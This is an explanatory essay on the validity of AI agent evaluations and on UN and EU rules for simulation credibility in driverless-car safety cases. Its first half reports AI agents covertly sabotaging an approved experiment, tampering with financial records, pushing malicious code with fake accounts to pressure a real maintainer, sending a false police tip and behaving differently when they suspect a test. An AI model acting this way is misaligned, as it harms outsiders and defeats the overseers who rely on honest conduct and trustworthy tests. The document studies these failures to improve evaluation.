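Anthropic reports that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail. It traces the behaviour to internet texts that portray AI as hostile and keen to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A fix that works on a famous scenario may not work on others, so Lynch and colleagues used Petri to look for different failures in the models of summer 2026. Their four case studies show how newer models handle a conflict with the people they work for, but none puts a life in danger, so they don't show whether any of these models would still cancel the alert.

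In one case study, the agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company, and its manager has decided to go ahead with an experiment despite the agent's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled or altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Only one of the 11 other models acted covertly, in a single run. In another case study, a company founder asks for help with records that would reveal a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

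Twenty runs per model is a small sample. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%. By the rule of three, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. The comparison between models is even weaker, because the researchers refined each scenario by trying it on a few models, and those models had more chances to fail.

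Suspecting a test did not have the same effect on Gemini as on Claude Opus 4. Gemini suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to establish a difference in either direction, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent always behaves better when it suspects a test.

### A real attack, replayed in simulation

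In July 2026 an agent attacked a real person during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had set several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

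In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected it and that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people involved "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained its actions. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software regularly replaces the history with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements implying that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let Mythos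 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the replies to its commands. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run observed. The researchers then told it outright, in a new section of the summary, not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm, while the sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

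Anthropic had obtained a similar result from its own incidents, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that when it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still took offensive actions.

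Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because AISI lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

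The replay is useful evidence of validity because the simulation reproduced a real attack. However, the researchers started the simulation when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so the replay shows that the attack was hard to stop but doesn't show how often one would begin. The replies were also simulated, and the model may have treated the added statements as part of an exercise.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 mistook real people for invented ones, which made it less likely to act safely. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that an agent will behave well in a test because it recognises the test. An agent that mistook a real fire or medical emergency for a drill might cancel the alert.

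### When an agent recognises the test

To find out how common such attacks are, AISI used Petri to create 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated, as they in fact were:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that replies were fabricated |
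|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that can distort the results of these tests. An agent may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overestimates the danger. It may also hold back because it thinks someone is testing its obedience to rules, and then the test underestimates the danger. Both beliefs can occur in the same run, and no single correction removes both errors.

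The result for Mythos 5 is the most trustworthy because it raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, and it had already attacked people on the real internet. Even so, the 60% rate is not a forecast. Each simulated exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, which makes a forbidden shortcut more tempting, and in the July tests Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs.

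Later Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the change. Both may have contributed. Rerunning the tests in a setting that the newer models cannot recognise as a test would help separate the two effects.

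A model can also score zero because practical obstacles stop it from completing an attack. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned such obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles, and the two later OpenAI models attacked more often.

Two tests of similar behaviour ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI, which develops both models, tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's exercises, Astra did worse, at 32% against Sol's 7%. The tests used different tasks and definitions, and Astra may also have held different beliefs about them. A developer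 that had run only OpenAI's test might have concluded that Astra would stay within its permitted target.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra so often recognised the tests. Transformer, which reports this, adds that Astra may have recognised them more often than was visible, since it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports even more signs of test awareness, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026.

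Models' awareness that they are being tested has become a larger problem within about a year. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic took this as a sign that its scenarios had to become more realistic.

Realism can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated setting whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Dish, an addition to Petri, gives the agent the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. But the case study dates from April 2026, several months before Astra. A setting that one generation of models cannot distinguish from real use needs checking again with the next, just as a track test validates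 a simulator only for the car tested.

### Does a contrived dilemma matter?

Anthropic itself called the scenario with the trapped executive "extremely contrived". It combined a threat of replacement, a lethal accident and an agent with the power to cancel the rescue, which a real company is unlikely ever to produce together. Designers of such tests also keep changing them until something goes wrong. The 96% rate for blackmail therefore applies to one scenario and can't be used as a failure rate for real use.

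The objection is a much weaker reason to dismiss the failures. Li, Sifakis and colleagues criticized driving tests that no car could physically pass, but the executive's scenario was easy to pass because the agent only had to leave the alert alone. The failure therefore shows that the models could choose a person's death over their own replacement, at least in a story.

Later events also support the reply. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case in which an agent had behaved like this in real use. Since then, as Lynch and colleagues recount, an agent has published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. In the July incident, another agent used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer. Both agents put pressure on a real person who stood in the way of their task, roughly as in the fictional blackmail scenario. However, neither case endangered a life,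 and there is still no real event comparable to the lethal scenario.

How much it matters that a scenario is invented depends on what the test is used to decide. The test provides almost no evidence about how many people AI agents will harm next year, but it can be quite useful to a hospital or factory deciding whether an agent may cancel emergency alerts. Requiring a person to confirm each cancellation takes little effort, and the decision to require it does not depend on how likely the failure is.

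### Tests that reached real people

A tester can avoid an unconvincing simulation by using the real internet, but then the test itself can do harm. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a false tip that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe the killer.

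Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions did not rule out forms in general. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. If it had, they might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

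The company took 72 days to notice. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that it found the tip in its own records on 28 September. The police heard of it only on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and called the delay unacceptable. Other tests from 2026 had very different times to detect:

| Event | When it happened | When the tester noticed |
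|---|---|---|
| Agents in AISI's exercise act against real people | 25 to 28 July | 28 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip | 18 July | 28 September |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | August |

The dates of AISI's incident come from its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, so nearly all the delay was in detecting it. Even a search for failures that have already happened can be incomplete. In the January case, Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic later screened about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

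The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. That seems fair for the known cases, but the tip was harmless only because a spam filter happened to stop it.

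Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. AISI paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

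These precautions can make the tests less realistic. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, it used Petri to simulate everything (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, AISI, 2026). No outsider could come to harm, but this was the test in which Astra usually stated that the replies were fabricated. Monitoring that could stop an agent before its messages reached outsiders would let testers use more realistic settings at an acceptable risk. Faster detection could therefore make tests of AI agents more valid.

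## United Nations rules on credible simulation

Makers of driverless cars will soon have to defend their simulations to a regulator in many countries, whereas Anthropic and AISI largely decide for themselves how realistic their tests of AI agents have to be. On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum in Geneva voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but only Regulation No. 185 can become binding by itself.

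### A binding text and a template

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply. In most of these places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the parties recognise each other's approvals. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties in a notification dated 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It will enter into force the day it is adopted, except for parties that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

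As of early December 2026, the text is still a draft. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells software for testing driverless cars, already says the regulation will take effect in January. That assumes too few parties will object to block it.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. American law requires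 vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN text is neither in the usual sense. China has based its national regulation on the draft but added more detailed provisions, according to forum minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that hand control back to a person when those conditions end. They leave out driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

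### The safety case

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles are no longer in use. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. For each driving system, the manufacturer then writes a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report those events to the authorities.

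Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van whenever braking could prevent a collision. The argument might be that the sensors detect the person within 0.3 seconds and the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The evidence might be 10,000 simulated crossings and a few dozen track tests of detection and braking. An assessor can question each part, for example by asking whether any track tests used a child-sized dummy.

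Safety cases became widely known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended requiring operators to show how they controlled the hazards of their own platforms, instead of only following detailed rules.

The UN requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no approach is considered better than another. This gives them a lot of latitude, since two earlier UN models of such a driver erred in opposite directions when Olleja and colleagues applied them to real near-crashes.

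### What the rules require of a simulation

Regulators use the word credibility for documented evidence that a simulation is valid enough for a stated use. The evidence has to cover the whole toolchain, which is the simulator together with the models and programs that feed it. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, lists what the draft required manufacturers to document:

- the toolchain's scope, limitations and assumptions
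- the sources of uncertainty, with estimates of numerical error
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any difference between simulation and reality.

Final amendments from June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, added a separate paragraph requiring the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This rules out the common shortcut of validating a simulator for one purpose and then using it for another. A toolchain that passes a pedestrian's exact position to the driving program can support a claim about braking, but its documented limits would have to exclude claims about detection.

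Numerical error comes from the calculation itself. A simulator moves the car forward in small time steps. If each step is a hundredth of a second and the simulator checks for contact only once per step, it can place a collision up to 14 centimetres too late for a car at 50 km/h. Engineers can estimate this error by halving the step and running the scenario again. This method cannot estimate an error in the model, such as a tyre with too much grip, because that error stays the same at every step size. Only a physical test will reveal it.

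The rules set no minimum accuracy for simulators. They require quality in proportion to the risk, so a crude simulator may be good enough to support a low-risk claim. London, who works for the simulator company rFpro, thinks the drafters avoided a threshold because accuracy depends so much on how users configure a simulation. An industry group within the standards body ASAM is trying to agree on measures of simulation quality. Until it does, manufacturers can report their simulators' accuracy in ways that nobody can compare.

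Requiring manufacturers to explain differences is also weaker than requiring them to remove them. For example, a manufacturer could correctly explain the one-second sensor lag in the replay by Wagner and colleagues and still use the simulator that left it out. The assessor would then have to check that the safety case allowed for the lag wherever it mattered.

As well as reviewing documents, an authority can run confirmatory tests, in which the assessor chooses scenarios and checks whether the car behaves as the safety case claims. The choice of scenarios depends on the system, its operating conditions and the manufacturer's claims, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The tests may be run in simulation if they stay within what the toolchain can do.

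Confirmatory tests in the manufacturer's own simulator can reveal scenarios that the manufacturer missed, but they share every error in that simulator. They are a good way to check whether the manufacturer was honest in its safety case, but there are too few of them to find rare failures reliably. If a car fails 1% of the scenarios an assessor might choose, it has an 82% chance of passing all 20 randomly chosen tests. An assessor could use the toolchain much more effectively by running an adversarial search in it, which the Commission's explanation does not appear to prevent.

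### Scenarios too dangerous to stage

Neither UN text requires manufacturers to repeat every simulated scenario in a physical test. Assessors consider the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests, and a manufacturer may fill a gap in one with evidence from another. A safety case can therefore cover a pile-up in fog with simulation alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the UN's earlier testing guidelines recommend that manufacturers compare simulated and physical tests and justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they compared.

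Extrapolation can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the simulated car slows by 8 metres per second every second and the real car by only 7.5. The stopping-distance formula from the braking example, $v^2/2b$, then gives:

| Speed | Simulated stopping distance | Real stopping distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 4.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 51.4 m | 3.2 m |

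In track tests at 30 km/h, a 0.3-metre difference in stopping distance between the real and simulated cars could easily go unnoticed amid the variation between runs, and the simulator would pass its validation. At 100 km/h, the real car would still be travelling at 25 km/h where the simulated one had stopped.

An engineer can foresee this error because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The manufacturer can allow for it or test the brakes alone at 100 km/h, which endangers nobody. Engineers have no comparable formula for predicting how a perception program's errors will change between a dummy in daylight and three people running from a burning car at night. Even in scenarios that testers can stage, simulators miss failures, as the track tests by Fremont and colleagues showed. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that such evidence supports a bounded assessment but does not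 establish that perception is robust.

In the most dangerous scenarios, the UN rules replace measurement with a justification. This is probably unavoidable, because the alternative is to leave those scenarios out. But the justification should separate what the manufacturer has measured, such as braking, from what it has assumed, such as how people behave in a panic.

### When the driving system fails

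The safety case must cover nominal, critical and failure situations. Nominal situations are ordinary driving, critical situations require prompt action to prevent a crash or make it less severe, and failure situations are those in which part of the driving system, such as a sensor or computer, has broken. The manufacturer must describe how the system responds to failures, whether by falling back to another mode of operation, relying on duplicate or differently designed components, or withdrawing automated functions.

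The usual last resort is a mitigated risk condition, in effect a stop in a place that reduces the danger. It closely resembles the "minimal risk condition" that the Cruise robotaxi was trying to reach in San Francisco. The drafters have not settled what makes such a stop acceptable. In September 2026, Canada proposed listing the possible stopping places, such as the lane, the shoulder or a parking space, and requiring the system to select one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Britain submitted a paper of open questions about how to define the condition and assess its risk, and what the car must do afterwards.

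A revised example in the draft guidance describes a system that fails to reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer documented. This example arguably would not cover the Cruise car pulling over after a side impact, because its design, though faulty, called for that response. The collision would have been reportable anyway. The group removed wording about the choice of stopping place and left for later the cases where that choice contributes to a collision.

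The manufacturer documents its own response, and the assessor judges whether it is adequate. The rules set no time to detect or time to recover, although both would be natural requirements here. A tester can still measure both times by fault injection and put them in the safety case, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for them.

The rules also require the car to store data about safety-related events. The June amendments to the global text require images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the first impact counted as the event, the recording would include the whole 5.6 seconds during which Uber's program misread the pedestrian in Tempe. In San Francisco, it would end 1.8 seconds before the Cruise car came to its final stop, so the images would show most of the dragging but not the end.

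Manufacturers may also have to report warning signs that precede crashes. The European Commission tested some candidates on SHRP2, a large American record of everyday driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is useful for comparing fleets, but crashes are so rare that most of the short distances it flagged would be harmless.

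### The European regulation and the ISO specification

The EU already has binding requirements of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Its 2022 text judges a simulation toolchain by five properties:

- capability, meaning what it can simulate and what risks come with its use
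- accuracy, meaning how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness, meaning how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, meaning what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, meaning how well it suits the system and conditions under assessment.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes these requirements as a useful baseline, but says they are general and qualitative, and aimed at certification rather than scientific rigour. It also criticises existing frameworks, including the European one, for assessing simulation models one at a time and relying too much on declarations. Suppose a sensor model and a brake model each respond 0.1 seconds too early, and the manufacturer accepts errors of up to 0.15 seconds in each. Both models pass, but together they make the simulated car brake 0.2 seconds earlier than the real car would, a difference of 2.8 metres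 at 50 km/h.

The EU regulation is more definite than the UN rules in one respect. A footnote to the 2022 text suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from road driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 900 million miles, more than four times what Waymo has driven. The limit is not a fixed requirement, since manufacturers may use other measures and methods if they can justify them.

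The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has added a voluntary specification, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, for qualifying a virtual test environment by its performance, development process and use. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, before it has the wider agreement needed for a full standard. The environment's use matters because a simulator can match every track test and still give misleading results in snow that its developers never modelled. Complying with the specification could give a manufacturer a recognised way to organise the evidence that the UN rules require, but it would not determine how much error is acceptable for a particular claim.

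### Reasonable coverage

The UN rules require the safety case to show "reasonable coverage", though not complete coverage, of foreseeable conditions and events, including those at the limits of the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. Foretellix quotes a requirement to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that coverage. The manufacturer chooses all three, and the assessor can reject the safety case if the resulting coverage is not reasonable.

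Suppose one manufacturer divides its driving conditions into 100 categories and runs one test in each of 95. Another divides the same conditions into 10,000 categories and tests 6,000. The first reports 95% coverage and the second 60%, but the first has covered less than 1% of the second's categories. A coverage target therefore can't be interpreted unless the categories are specified. Sifakis calls for an accepted theory of coverage for choosing them, but none exists.

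Foretellix goes further and interprets the rules to mean that miles driven are not evidence. The paragraphs it quotes show only that miles alone are not enough, since road driving is one of the three sources of evidence that assessors must combine. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in the stricter interpretation.

The text also expects manufacturers to generate scenarios from data, expert knowledge and random sampling, and to use suitable techniques for exploring the range of possible settings. Adversarial search fits this description but is not required, since a manufacturer could meet the wording with a grid or random sampling alone.

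The rules also set no failure rate. Sidley notes that the global text contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements, although some duties sound absolute, such as the one that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that when the forum discussed the drafts in March 2026, Japan's delegate explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer has to supply a reasoned argument that the assessor accepts.

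### An argument written by the manufacturer

There are good reasons to prefer such an argument to fixed pass marks. A robotaxi in a desert city and a lorry on an Alpine motorway face different dangers, so one list of tests would fit neither well. Developers can also tune a system to a published list. Given the inconsistency that Li and colleagues found, a hundred passes on known tests would provide little evidence of how a system performs in the scenarios between them. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle licensing authorities, supports the draft's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements.

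Fixed tests do have the advantage that an outsider can repeat them and the result is not negotiable. A safety case is harder to check. The company that writes it wants approval and looks for evidence that the system is safe, whereas adversarial testers look for ways it can fail.

In 2006 a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX had a similar weakness in its assumptions about pilots.

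Much therefore depends on the assessor. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed stating explicitly that an assessor can name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also proposed letting the assessor vary scenarios the manufacturer had already tested. The assessor could then do something close to adversarial testing, provided the authority has the staff and computers. A small authority may have neither. Because approvals from one country count in others, manufacturers might prefer to apply where the assessment is least demanding.

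The drafters know of other gaps. In late September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. Japan raised the problem of driving systems in which a single AI model handles everything from reading camera images to deciding how to drive. Engineers may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or trace the cause of an accident, which makes it harder to argue about anything except its results. The official guidance on interpreting both texts will not come up for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the regulation takes effect in January, the first assessors will have to start without that guidance. A second working group will review the provisions on testing and credibility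 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.
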